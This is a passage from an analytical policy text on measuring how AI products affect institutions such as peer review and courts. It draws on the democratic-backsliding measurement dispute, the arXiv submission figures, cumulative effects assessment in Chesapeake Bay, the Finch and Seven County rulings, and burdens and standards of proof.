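Each indicator then needs a validity check, to test whether it measures what the author says it does. Agreement between observers is not enough. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, give the deliberately silly example of calling a country democratic if its name contains the word "democratic". Everyone would code each country the same way, but they would all count North Korea as a democracy. A better check is to apply the indicator to a case that nobody disputes. If a newspaper's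 owner is known to have blocked stories for years, a measure of the paper's independence that stayed level throughout is useless.

The indicator also needs to be able to show a decline. If 99 per cent of newspapers meet a standard because it is very low, most of them could get much worse before the figure changed. And the author has to decide how to combine indicators. Suppose a newspaper scores 0.9 out of 1 for accuracy and 0 for independence. Averaging the scores gives 0.45, but multiplying them gives 0. Knutsen and colleagues recommend multiplying when each quality is necessary, so that a high score on one cannot make up for the absence of another.

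### The dispute over democratic backsliding

Political scientists have tried to measure whether democracy is weakening around the world. Many believe it is, and they call the decline democratic backsliding. Much of the evidence comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg with about 4,200 country experts. The experts answer questions such as whether an election was free and fair, and V-Dem combines their ratings with some factual data. Its 2023 report concluded that the level of democracy experienced by the average person in the world had fallen back to where it was in 1986.

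Little and Meng looked for the same decline in facts that require little judgement (*Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, 2024). They expected governing parties to be losing fewer elections if leaders were undermining democracy. But those parties had lost at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached their term limits seriously tried to evade them in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, because governments were jailing more journalists but fewer had been murdered since about 2008. An index of twelve indicators, which left out the figures on journalists, was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

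Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap. The experts may have become harsher as news coverage of backsliding increased. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for individual experts who are unusually strict, but not for all of them becoming stricter together. Alternatively, leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. Little and Meng think the first explanation accounts for at least part of the gap, because leaders should still win more elections if the subtler methods worked. They argue that the evidence for a global decline is too weak, but do not claim to have shown that democracy is stable.

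V-Dem researchers Knutsen and colleagues replied that most of the twelve indicators set a low bar, so a country can deteriorate considerably before its score drops. The index also gives term limits the same weight as the right to vote. Term limits can wrongly suggest improvement, as in Turkey, which adopted them while President Erdoğan was centralising power. More than two-fifths of the yearly country scores are missing data for at least a quarter of the indicators.

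They also checked whether general gloom had affected the experts. Gloom should have lowered most countries' scores, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Ratings of free expression and censorship were among those that fell most often, while ratings of vote buying and election authorities fell least. V-Dem lets experts revise their old scores, but from 2019 on fewer than 1.4 per cent did so for any of the variables examined, and the revisions did not lean towards pessimism.

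The uneven pattern is good evidence against a uniform bias. The lack of revisions is weaker evidence, because an expert whose standards have tightened might apply them to new years without revising the old scores, which would produce the drift that worries Little and Meng.

V-Dem later ran an experiment to test whether thinking about the world first changes how its experts rate their own country. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 of these experts, 88 per cent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. About half were asked about the world first, and the rest about their own country first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), those asked about the world first rated their own country's trend at 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the others. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs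 from −0.11 to 0.02, so chance could explain it. Oddly, being asked about the world first did make experts significantly gloomier about trends in their country's restaurants.

Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism is unlikely to be driving V-Dem's results. Their experiment makes a large, immediate effect less likely, but a single survey question is a poor substitute for ten years of alarming headlines, which both groups had presumably read. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part, and the interval is wide enough to include a modest effect.

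Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Little and Meng mostly examined whether voters can still remove a government. V-Dem also rates freedom of expression and civil society, which a government can restrict for years before the restrictions affect an election. The results also depend on the period compared. Knutsen and colleagues find it hard to see a global trend in one-year changes, but many more countries show a significant decline over ten-year periods. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, note that both sides agree democracy is eroding in at least some countries.

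Combining methods may help. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, map observable facts to expert scores, which keeps the broader definition of democracy while reducing reliance on personal judgement. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to the available measures, adds records of individual events. These records show how erosion happens in practice but are hard to combine into comparisons between countries.

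The dispute is a reason for developers to choose a safety case's indicators before seeing the data and to include both counts and expert ratings, since they go wrong in different ways. If the two disagree, the developer has to explain why and cannot report only the more favourable one. A developer also could not cite Little and Meng to show that an institution is unharmed, since they found only that the evidence of decline was weak.

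### Damage that shows up somewhere else

When an institution is hard to measure directly, researchers can look for effects on people who depend on it. Gao, Lee and Murphy did this for American local newspapers in *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020). After a newspaper closed, the local government's borrowing costs rose by about 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, which adds $25,000 to $55,000 a year in interest on a $50 million bond. Gao and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss of scrutiny. Government wages and deficits also tended to rise after closures, and lenders would reasonably charge more if nobody was watching how officials spent the money.

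Borrowing costs are a useful measure because lenders lose money if they misjudge the risk, and a newspaper or a council would find it hard to manipulate the rates. But borrowing costs reflect only one of a newspaper's functions, the scrutiny of public money. They reveal little about whether it reports accurately on schools or crime. The study also relied on closures, which have dates. If a newspaper stayed open but replaced its council reporter with AI-written summaries of press releases, scrutiny might suffer just as much, but researchers would have no obvious date from which to measure the change.

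Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya measured trust in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021). They combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of mobile internet coverage between 2008 and 2017. Networks reached different regions at different times, so the researchers could treat the expansion as a natural experiment. On average, people approved less of their government after mobile internet arrived.

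At least some of the lost confidence came from people learning something true, so not all of it should count as damage done by the internet. The loss appeared only where the government did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where the traditional media were censored. Mobile internet also made people more aware of real corruption. When scandals such as the Panama Papers broke, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with mobile internet coverage.

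### What the arXiv figures show

Scientists use arXiv, a free online archive, to share papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are on topic and meet basic standards, but do not review them in depth. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose further in October, to 42,152, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

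These figures are good evidence that more work is arriving. To show the load on each moderator, arXiv would also have to report how many moderators it has and how long they spend on each paper. If the number of moderators had also doubled, each would have about as many papers to check as before.

The October record does not show that the cap failed. Doubling in two years means growth of about 3 per cent a month, which would have brought October to roughly 41,500 submissions without any cap. The figure was slightly higher, but submissions vary with the academic calendar, and one month is too short to separate that variation from the effect of the cap. The cap applies to each submitter, so it may not affect most scientists, and a team that writes four papers a month could have two members submit them.

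The counts show even less about quality. The additional papers could be padding, or they could report sound results that AI helped scientists reach sooner. Moderators did notice more "thin papers of narrow scope", which is some evidence that quality fell. But their standards may have changed, as may those of V-Dem's experts. Moderators who have read a great deal about AI-generated papers, and who have twice as many papers to check, may judge the same paper more harshly than they would have two years ago.

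A fairer test would be to take 200 papers at random from September 2024 and 200 from September 2026, remove the dates, and ask specialists whether each paper's main result is correct and new. Even then, the results might be hard to interpret. Suppose 90 per cent of 20,000 papers were sound in 2024, and 60 per cent of 40,000 in 2026. The number of sound papers would have risen from 18,000 to 24,000, and the number of unsound ones from 2,000 to 16,000. Whether science was worse off would depend on how easily readers could tell the sound papers from the unsound ones.

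*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) describes how damage to an institution could stay hidden. If AI increases submissions faster than journals can find reviewers, peer review gets worse while papers and reviews keep appearing. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure whether this is happening, but it explains why a safety argument should not use an institution's level of activity as evidence that it is healthy.

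### How indicators fail

People change their behaviour when they know what someone is counting. Knutsen and colleagues describe a test for election fraud that examines the second digits of reported vote totals, because officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Once researchers publish the test, those officials can choose the digits at random. A company could also get around a measure without breaking any rule. If it promised not to increase the number of papers sent to journals, its writing tool could combine three short papers into one long one. The count would fall, but reviewers would have as much to read as before. Spot checks make measures harder to manipulate, as do indicators that the company cannot influence, such as the price of a bond.

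A figure can also change because people get better at recording the problem. Suppose officials interfere with 100 news stories every year, and reporters' unions learn of 50 cases one year and 75 a few years later, after setting up a hotline. Recorded interference has risen by half, but actual interference hasn't changed. Little and Meng raise this possibility about the data on jailed and murdered journalists, since recent cases may be easier to find. One remedy is to have the same people assess old and new cases together. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected earlier dates, going back to 1900, partly so that they judge the present against a longer history.

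Trust is the hardest indicator to interpret, because less of it can be a good thing. If a newspaper has been inventing sources, its readers should trust it less once they find out, and a product that helped expose the fraud would have done them a service. Censorship can keep trust high by hiding failures. A survey of trust therefore needs a measure of performance beside it. If trust falls while the newspaper remains accurate, something may be misleading its readers. Readers may be in more danger when accuracy collapses and trust holds steady, and a survey of trust alone would not detect this.

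People's behavior can be more informative than their survey answers. Lovén suggests offering an AI-free version of a service and counting how many people choose it. This would show whether they still accept the institution's decisions when AI helps to make them, though Lovén concedes that such measures lag behind the change they track.

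## Adding up many small contributions

No one can tell from a falling indicator alone which product is responsible. If twelve companies sell writing tools that each add a little to the same scientific reviewers' workload, each company can truthfully call its own addition minor. Environmental planners have dealt with this problem for decades.

Suppose algae will choke a river and kill its trout if more than 1,000 kilograms of phosphorus enter it in a year. The river already receives 900. Twelve builders apply, one after another, to build housing estates that will each add 20. The first builder's consultant reports, correctly, that the estate will raise the load by 2.2 per cent. The other eleven consultants report much the same, the load reaches 1,140 kilograms and the trout die. The last estate appears the least harmful, because its 20 kilograms add only 1.8 per cent to a load that has already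 grown to 1,120.

American rules written in 1978 recognised that "individually minor but collectively significant" actions can cause serious damage. Cumulative effects assessment, which developed to deal with such actions, adds a project's effects to those of other past, present and expected activities.

### How the sum works

An ordinary assessment traces the effects of one project, while a cumulative assessment starts with the thing worth protecting, in this case the trout, and covers everything that affects it.

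The assessor then sets a boundary in space and time that includes the water where the trout feed and breed, the land that drains into it, and enough years to cover several generations of fish. The boundary follows county borders only where they coincide with the limits of the trout's range.

The third step is to list everything inside the boundary that affects the trout, including farms, septic tanks and anglers. Deciding which future projects to include is harder. British rules cover "existing and/or approved" projects, so an assessor looking at the first estate could leave out the eleven applications that nobody has approved yet. A longer list would include them, but also some estates that builders will never finish.

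The next choice is the baseline. Today's load of 900 kilograms is a reasonable baseline for estimating what the next estate will add, but it leaves out what people have already added. If the river received only 300 kilograms before there were farms and towns along it, people have already added 600 of the 700 kilograms that the trout can tolerate on top of that.

The assessor can now compare the total of 1,140 kilograms with the threshold of 1,000. But real effects often interact as well as add up. Trout might survive extra phosphorus or a warm summer but not both, so the assessor also needs some model of how the pressures combine.

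The last step is to assign shares, and biological evidence cannot determine how. With 100 kilograms to spare, the council has several options, each fair to some of the parties. It could allow each of the twelve estates 8.3 kilograms, approve the first five and refuse the other seven, or approve all twelve and make the farmers cut 140 kilograms.

All six steps also apply to scientific peer review. The thing to protect is careful checking of papers, and the boundary includes everyone who reviews for a discipline, wherever they live. The list of contributors includes every company's writing tools, the growth of universities and the pressure on scientists to publish. The threshold is the hardest to set because nobody knows how many papers a reviewer can take on before the checking breaks down. An experimenter could look for it by planting errors in papers, giving reviewers different workloads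 and finding the workload at which they start to miss the errors.

### What goes wrong in practice

Duinker and Greig, in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), concluded that the assessments then being done were doing more harm than good. They attributed much of the problem to the fact that a developer usually produces the assessment as part of an application for one project, so its purpose is to get that project approved. They also found that assessors understood too little about ecological thresholds and handled future developments badly.

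The setting helps explain why assessors often make the mistake of drawing the boundary around the project instead of the thing being protected. A consultant who studies 500 metres of river on either side of one estate will find only that estate's phosphorus, but the trout are exposed to phosphorus from all twelve estates. An AI company makes the same mistake if it counts only the papers its own users submit.

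Baselines also drift, as Pauly described in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal, so a long decline looks like a series of small ones. Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) found the same pattern among fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, who had never seen the fish that were missing.

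In the earlier example of twenty chatbots, each is compared with the products already on sale, so the baseline shifts with every software release. The remedy is to fix a date and keep the data from it. Conditions at that date need not have been better than they are now. Peer review in 1990 was slower and arguably more closed than it is today, so a 1990 baseline would show how much has changed without showing that reviewers ought to return to earlier practices.

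### A pollution budget for Chesapeake Bay

The largest attempt to add up all the contributions to a diffuse harm concerns pollution in Chesapeake Bay, an estuary on the American east coast. Nitrogen and phosphorus enter the Bay from farms, streets, sewage works and the air. They feed algae, which use up the oxygen and leave "dead zones" where fish cannot live. The land that drains into the Bay covers 64,000 square miles in six states and the District of Columbia, so no single polluter or government could fix the problem.

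In December 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a legal limit on total pollution entering the Chesapeake Bay, which it called a "pollution diet". According to its *Chesapeake Bay TMDL Executive Summary* (2010), EPA started with the states' standards for oxygen, clarity, algae and underwater grasses in 92 parts of the Bay. It then used models fitted to decades of measurements to estimate how much pollution would still let the water meet those standards. EPA limited nitrogen to 185.9 million pounds a year and phosphorus to 12.5 million pounds, each about a quarter less than before. It also limited sediment, and capped the nitrogen falling directly from the air onto tidal waters at a further 15.7 million pounds.

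EPA then divided the limits into 19 portions, one for each combination of state and major river basin, according to its *Section 6. Establishing the Allocations for the Basin-Jurisdictions* (2014). Three rules guided the division. Together, the portions had to let every part of the Bay meet its standards. The basins whose pollution did the most damage per pound had to do the most to repair that damage. Every reduction that a state tracked and reported counted towards its target.

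The second rule departs from equal percentage cuts. If a pound of nitrogen from one river does twice the damage of a pound from another, cutting a pound from the first brings twice the improvement. According to *Development of the Chesapeake Bay Watershed Total Maximum Daily Load Allocation* (Linker, Batiuk and colleagues, 2013), planners first settled how much effort to ask of each state, then set the overall reduction so that the Bay would have enough oxygen, and finally made further adjustments to control algae in the James River.

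| | Nitrogen limit (million pounds a year) | Share | Phosphorus limit (million pounds a year) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 73.93 | 40% | 2.93 | 23% |
| Virginia | 53.42 | 29% | 5.36 | 43% |
| Maryland | 39.09 | 21% | 2.72 | 22% |
| New York | 8.77 | 5% | 0.57 | 5% |
| West Virginia | 5.45 | 3% | 0.59 | 5% |
| Delaware | 2.95 | 2% | 0.26 | 2% |
| District of Columbia | 2.32 | 1% | 0.12 | 1% |

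Each state divided its portion among its own sources and wrote a plan for staying within it. EPA judged that only two of the seven draft plans would meet the nitrogen and phosphorus limits if carried out, and that none gave enough assurance that the measures would be carried out. It drafted "backstops", tighter limits that it could impose itself, but dropped most of them after the states improved their plans. Progress checks followed every two years, and all the necessary measures were due by 2025.

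The region missed that deadline for nitrogen by a wide margin. In August 2026, Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals* reported that nitrogen had fallen from 297.1 million pounds in 2009 to 252.7 million in 2025, against a goal of 219.5 million. The region achieved 57 per cent of the planned reduction for nitrogen and 90 per cent for phosphorus, and it met its goal for sediment. It has now missed all three of its deadlines, according to SEJ's *Decades Later, Big Gap Persists For Key Chesapeake Bay Pollution Goals* (2026).

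Much of the explanation is that some sources are easier to regulate than others. Sewage works have pipes and permits, and their upgrades supplied 64 per cent of the nitrogen reduction since 2009. *The Nonpoint Source Challenge* identifies runoff from fields and streets, which has neither pipes nor permits, as the largest remaining source and the main obstacle. It adds that decades of effort to control runoff have not produced the improvement that planners expected. EPA had authority over permit holders, so it aimed its backstops at them, and its strongest threat fell on the sources that were already easiest to control.

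New contributions also appeared as the reservoir behind Conowingo Dam filled with sediment. The reservoir used to trap nutrients coming down the Susquehanna River, but now it lets more of them through. Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland agreed to deal with this load under a separate joint plan. According to EPA (2024), the plan's first phase calls for cutting nitrogen by 1.675 million pounds by 2025, a quarter of the total reduction.

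The measure of progress has also changed. A 25 per cent cut to 185.9 million pounds implies a starting load of about 248 million, but the Chesapeake Bay Program now puts the 2009 load at 297.1 million. The two figures may cover different sources, and the announcement of the results does not reconcile them. Improving a model is sensible, but readers can't compare the two documents to find out whether the states kept their 2010 promise. A company that changes its indicator halfway through a safety case should recalculate the old figures on the new basis and publish both.

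These results are also model estimates of what the states' measures achieve, so they are weaker evidence than measured improvements in the water would be. They cannot show how much the budget itself accomplished, because nobody knows what the load would have been without it. But the budget clearly made it possible to see the shortfall and divide it among the states. By these estimates, Maryland has reached 99 per cent of its nitrogen goal, so the remaining shortfall is mostly upstream or across the Potomac.

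The states will keep working towards the present targets until 2030, then revise them and aim to meet the new ones by 2040. They may need continued support from the federal government. Willis (2026) reported in November, in *After Trump order targeted Chesapeake Bay cleanup, feds say they remain committed*, that federal regulators were not abandoning the cleanup, despite a presidential order that had alarmed the Bay's supporters.

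### How far downstream must an assessor look?

Adding up contributions requires deciding what counts as part of each one. Two supreme courts recently gave different answers in cases about oil.

In the British case, a developer wanted to pump oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years. Its environmental assessment counted the greenhouse gases released at the site but left out those from burning the oil. The county council accepted the assessment and gave permission. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision and won in the UK Supreme Court by three votes to two (*R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council*, 2024).

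The majority treated the question as one of cause and effect. Everyone agreed that if the project went ahead, people would inevitably burn the oil, and the council could estimate the emissions by an established method. They were therefore effects of the project, wherever they occurred. The majority contrasted oil with steel, which manufacturers can turn into so many things that an assessor might reasonably decide that no meaningful estimate is possible. The ruling did not forbid the wells, because the law requires a council to know about serious harm before it decides but lets it approve the project anyway. (For protected habitats, European law is stricter, as the Waddenzee ruling established.)

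Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that emissions from burning oil were a matter for national policy, and that a local planning authority should not take practical control of the decision based on its own views about them.

The American case concerned a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had faulted the federal transport board for paying too little attention to the drilling the railway would encourage and the refining that would follow. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) did not require the board to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway. It also told courts to defer substantially to agencies on such questions.

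Under this ruling, an agency can't ignore a project's effects just because they are distant. As Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven Counties Decision* (2025) points out, the Court accepted that erosion from a project might harm fish many miles away. But the Court also said, in a passage quoted by Hogan Lovells, that a separate project can break "the chain of proximate causation", even if it is a foreseeable result of the first one.

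Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) objects that ordinary negligence law often holds people responsible for what others foreseeably do next. For example, a landlord who refuses to fix a tenant's lock may be liable if a burglar breaks in. The post argues that the Court needed a reason to apply a narrower rule here, and that it discussed causation in only one paragraph.

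The rulings differ partly because the facts do. The Surrey wells would produce the oil themselves, while the railway would carry oil that other companies chose to drill. But the courts also reasoned differently. The British majority asked whether the effect was certain and could be estimated, and Surrey's lack of power over refineries and cars did not excuse it. The American court gave weight to whether the agency had any authority over the later project.

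Neither ruling binds an AI company writing a safety case, but the contrast between oil and steel is useful to a reviewer. A tool sold for writing journal articles is close to oil, since most of its output is meant for journals. A general-purpose model looks more like steel. But the steel comparison is too generous to a company that runs the model on its own servers. Unlike a steelmaker, which can't see how its steel is used after sale, the company can sample what people use the model for and estimate how many of the results are scientific papers. A developer has a better excuse for not making this estimate if anyone can download the model and run it privately.

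### The American rules on cumulative effects

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) removed the 1978 rule's definition of cumulative impacts in 2020, restored it in 2022, and revoked all its NEPA regulations in February 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. A final rule of 8 January 2026 confirmed the revocation, and CEQ now lists its earlier rules as no longer in effect.

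Several agencies followed in July 2025 by cutting back their own procedures, in some cases replacing regulations with guidance that does not bind them. The Interior Department, which manages large areas of federal land, rescinded over 80 per cent of its NEPA regulations in February 2026. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026), this removed the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts.

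NEPA itself remains in force. Duquesne Law's *NEPA, Reconsidered* concludes that the Seven County ruling narrows but does not abolish the study of cumulative effects, tying it more closely to the agency's own action and powers. An agency may still add up all the contributions, but no government-wide regulation requires it to. Kranz and Perls (2025) note in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that an agency need not analyse the effects of separate projects outside its control. For the river, this could mean twelve lawful assessments that each cover only 20 kilograms.

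### Who should own the total?

Somebody has to be responsible for the total, and the three main candidates are the companies that develop AI models, the organisations that deploy them for particular uses, and a public body.

Developers have the best view of how people use their models, but each sees only its own customers, and competition law may make rivals wary of pooling their figures. Their separate estimates also would not necessarily add up to the right total. In the simple queue described earlier, waits are proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. If two identical products each add five percentage points to the load, u rises from 80 to 90 per cent and the wait rises from 4 units to 9. The first product to arrive adds about 1.7 units and the second about 3.3. But if each company estimates how much the wait would fall if it alone withdrew, both answer about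 3.3, and their estimates total about 6.7 units when the two products together added only 5.

The EPA avoided this puzzle by dividing up pounds of pollution among polluters rather than the resulting harm, such as dead fish. Pounds add up to the same total regardless of which polluter arrived first. An institution could similarly divide the load it can bear, measured for example in papers per reviewer, among those who add to it, and have one body work out how the combined load affects quality.

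Some scholars of AI governance favour having each deployer assess only the risks of its own uses of AI, leaving out systemic risks. A hospital or a publisher knows its staff and the people it serves, and can work backwards from a specific harm. It has no comparable knowledge of AI's effects on society as a whole, and many deployers are small businesses that could not find out. The same scholars doubt that developers should manage risk alone, since harm often arises from the interaction of products and organisations that no single company oversees.

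The objection is that nobody then assesses the total. Suppose the reviewers in a discipline can absorb 5,000 extra papers a month, and 200 deployers each offer a writing tool that adds 50. Each deployer can correctly show that its tool uses 1 per cent of the spare capacity, but together the tools add 10,000 papers, twice as many as the reviewers can absorb. The scholars' proposal begins with policymakers mapping the whole system and brings in outside experts, which would help to reveal where the papers come from. But mapping the system doesn't set a limit, and the proposal gives no one a clear duty to add up the contributions and act when they exceed one.

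That leaves a public body to look at the total, and the two oil cases also point to one. Lord Sales thought national government, not a county, should deal with the emissions, and the American court excused a transport board from studying projects it could not control. Both positions are reasonable if someone else is looking at the total, but if no one is, the accumulated damage goes unassessed.

A public owner would need the power to collect figures from every company, set a limit and make contributors reduce their share. The third power was incomplete in Chesapeake Bay, where EPA could count the runoff from farms but had much less ability to stop it. For AI and institutions, even the first power is mostly missing. A justice ministry could set a limit for court filings, but it would first have to learn which filings came from which tools. No ministry oversees a discipline's journals, so the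 owner there might have to be an association of publishers, which would have trouble getting its members to obey it.

The deployers' limited assessments would be much more useful if such a body existed. Developers could report how much their models produce, deployers could measure how much work each use creates, and the public body could add up the results. Until then, a company can still report its own contribution alongside its best estimate of everyone's combined contribution, and show how close that total is to the level that would harm the institution. It should not claim to be within its "fair share" if it chose that share itself.

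## Deciding who must prove what, and how strongly

A careful estimate of a product's effect can still leave its safety uncertain, as the smaller comparison of judgments with and without a drafting tool did. To reach a decision, a regulator needs a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and a standard of proof, which determines how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden.

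People who call a rule "strict" often confuse the burden of proof, which is who must prove the case, with the standard of proof, which is how strongly they must prove it. When the standard is "more likely than not", as in most injury lawsuits, the burden hardly matters. Whoever has it, the product stays on the market if harm is less than 50 per cent likely and leaves it if harm is more likely than that. But if the standard is 95 per cent, a regulator who must prove harm can't act when harm is 90 per cent likely, and a company that must prove safety loses its product when harm is 10 per cent likely. The burden alone decides the outcome whenever the likelihood of harm is between 5 and 95 per cent.

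A regulator should decide who must prove what, and how strongly, before anyone sees the data, because afterwards each side will argue for whichever rule gives it the result it wants. Companies also need to know in advance how much evidence to collect. The drug company Takeda had already applied to sell a diabetes drug, alogliptin, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened its requirements in 2008. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that the FDA might refuse approval for lack of data on heart risks, which Takeda's finished trials could no longer supply.

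### A rule for setting the threshold

The simplest way to choose a standard is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of restricting a harmless product, H the cost of permitting a harmful one, and p the probability that the product is harmful. Restricting it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Permitting it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is p × H. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

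p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + H).

If C is 1 and H is 9, the threshold is 1/10, so a regulator should restrict the product once harm is more than 10 per cent likely. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent.

The formula also works in reverse. A regulator who restricts any product with more than a 5 per cent chance of being harmful is treating a wrongly permitted product as 19 times as costly as a wrongly restricted one. Anyone who finds that ratio absurd for a particular product should argue for a different standard. (The 95 per cent in a confidence interval is a different quantity. It describes how reliable a statistical method is over many uses, and p also depends on what people knew before the study.)

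The rule assumes a single, final choice, but it is often possible to wait for better evidence. Suppose p is 20 per cent, C is 1 and H is 9, with both costs spread evenly over ten years. Permanently restricting the product has an expected cost of 0.8, and permanently permitting it has an expected cost of 1.8. If a one-year study could settle the question, keeping the product off the market for that year would have an expected cost of 0.08, plus the price of the study. Selling it during the study would raise the 0.08 to 0.18, still far less than the cost of either permanent decision.

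That last figure depends on the harm stopping when sales stop. If one year of use did all the damage and nobody could repair it, the loss from selling during the study would be 1.8, the same as if nobody ever studied the product. Restrictions can also do irreversible damage, for instance if a small company goes bankrupt while it waits.

The rule also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. If a chatbot company bears all of C but only a twentieth of H, because the rest falls on people waiting for hearings, then with the same figures its own losses are 1 and 0.45. It would withdraw the product only if harm were more than 69 per cent likely. The company might be honest about the evidence and still choose a threshold about seven times as high as the one that counts everyone's losses. It also knows its own losses in detail, while nobody may have tried to add up those of the people waiting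 for hearings.

### Cockles in the Wadden Sea

European law on protected habitats sets one of the highest standards in use. In 1999 and 2000, the Dutch government licensed a fishing cooperative to dredge for cockles in the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area. Two conservation groups objected that dredging permanently damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most of the studies did not clearly show significant harm. If the objectors had been required to prove harm, they would probably have lost.

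The case reached the European Court of Justice, which ruled on it in *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually known as the Waddenzee ruling. The Court held that an authority must order a full assessment of an activity unless objective information rules out a significant effect on the site. The authority may then approve the activity only where "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" that it will not harm the site's integrity.

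This test is less absolute than it sounds. An effect counts as significant only if it is likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives, so nobody has to prove that dredging will have no effect at all. A government can also approve a project that fails the test if there is no alternative, there is an overriding public interest in the project, and the government compensates for the damage. It then has to admit that it is accepting harm in exchange for another benefit, which is more honest than overstating the evidence that the project is safe.

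The European Court of Justice also treated each yearly licence as a new project needing its own assessment, even though the dredging had gone on for years. A similar rule for AI would require a company to make a new safety argument for each major version, rather than rely on the absence of complaints about the last one.

Applying the whole standard to chatbots would be harder to defend. Protected sites cover a limited area, and a refused project can often go somewhere else, so H is large compared with C. A chatbot for drafting claims may be the only help some users can afford. Reasonable doubt about its effect on the courts will also remain for many years, so it would almost certainly fail the Waddenzee standard. Most of its competitors would fail too, and quite possibly so would word processors.

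### Supplying data and proving safety

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, places a different kind of burden on companies. Article 5 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) is headed "No data, no market". Where the law requires registration, a company must register a substance, with information about its hazards, before making or selling it in the EU. The Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance describes this as placing the burden of proof on companies.

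But registration only obliges the company to supply data, not to prove safety. To restrict a substance already on the market, the authorities generally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. For substances on a special list of the most worrying ones, the burden of proof moves to the company, which must obtain permission by showing either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. A regulator could do the same for AI, requiring every large developer to report how people use its models, and to prove safety only for the uses that cause most concern.

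A duty to supply data is only useful if someone checks the data. The campaign group ClientEarth, in *Demand #5 for REACH reform*, reports that 93 per cent of the dossiers checked by the European Chemicals Agency lacked vital information on hazards and exposure. The dossiers that officials chose to check may have been worse than average, and ClientEarth was arguing for tougher penalties. Even so, the "no data, no market" rule has let companies sell chemicals without supplying all the data.

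### The precautionary principle

Waddenzee and REACH both draw on the precautionary principle, which comes in several strengths. The 1992 Rio Declaration states a mild version, that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people disagree with that. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, and some would forbid the activity until that burden is met.

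The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that they are paralysing because every option carries some risk, including regulation. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease it would have treated. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks it appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, often fearing a new danger more than a familiar one. He still accepts special precautions against catastrophes and some irreversible harms.

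The objection applies to the courts. Banning the chatbot protects them from extra filings but also leaves some tenants unable to claim back their deposits, so calling the ban the cautious option requires deciding whose loss counts.

Defenders reply that Sunstein is attacking a version of the precautionary principle that few of them hold. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to situations where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the bolder options could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. This avoids the paralysis, but the principle then applies to fewer cases. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer cares a great deal about what she might gain from a chatbot, so Gardiner's version probably wouldn't justify banning it.

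Other defenders of precaution appeal to history. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged that only four were. This is a good reply to the critics' list but weaker evidence about precaution in general, because a harmless product that regulators kept off the market rarely becomes a famous case.

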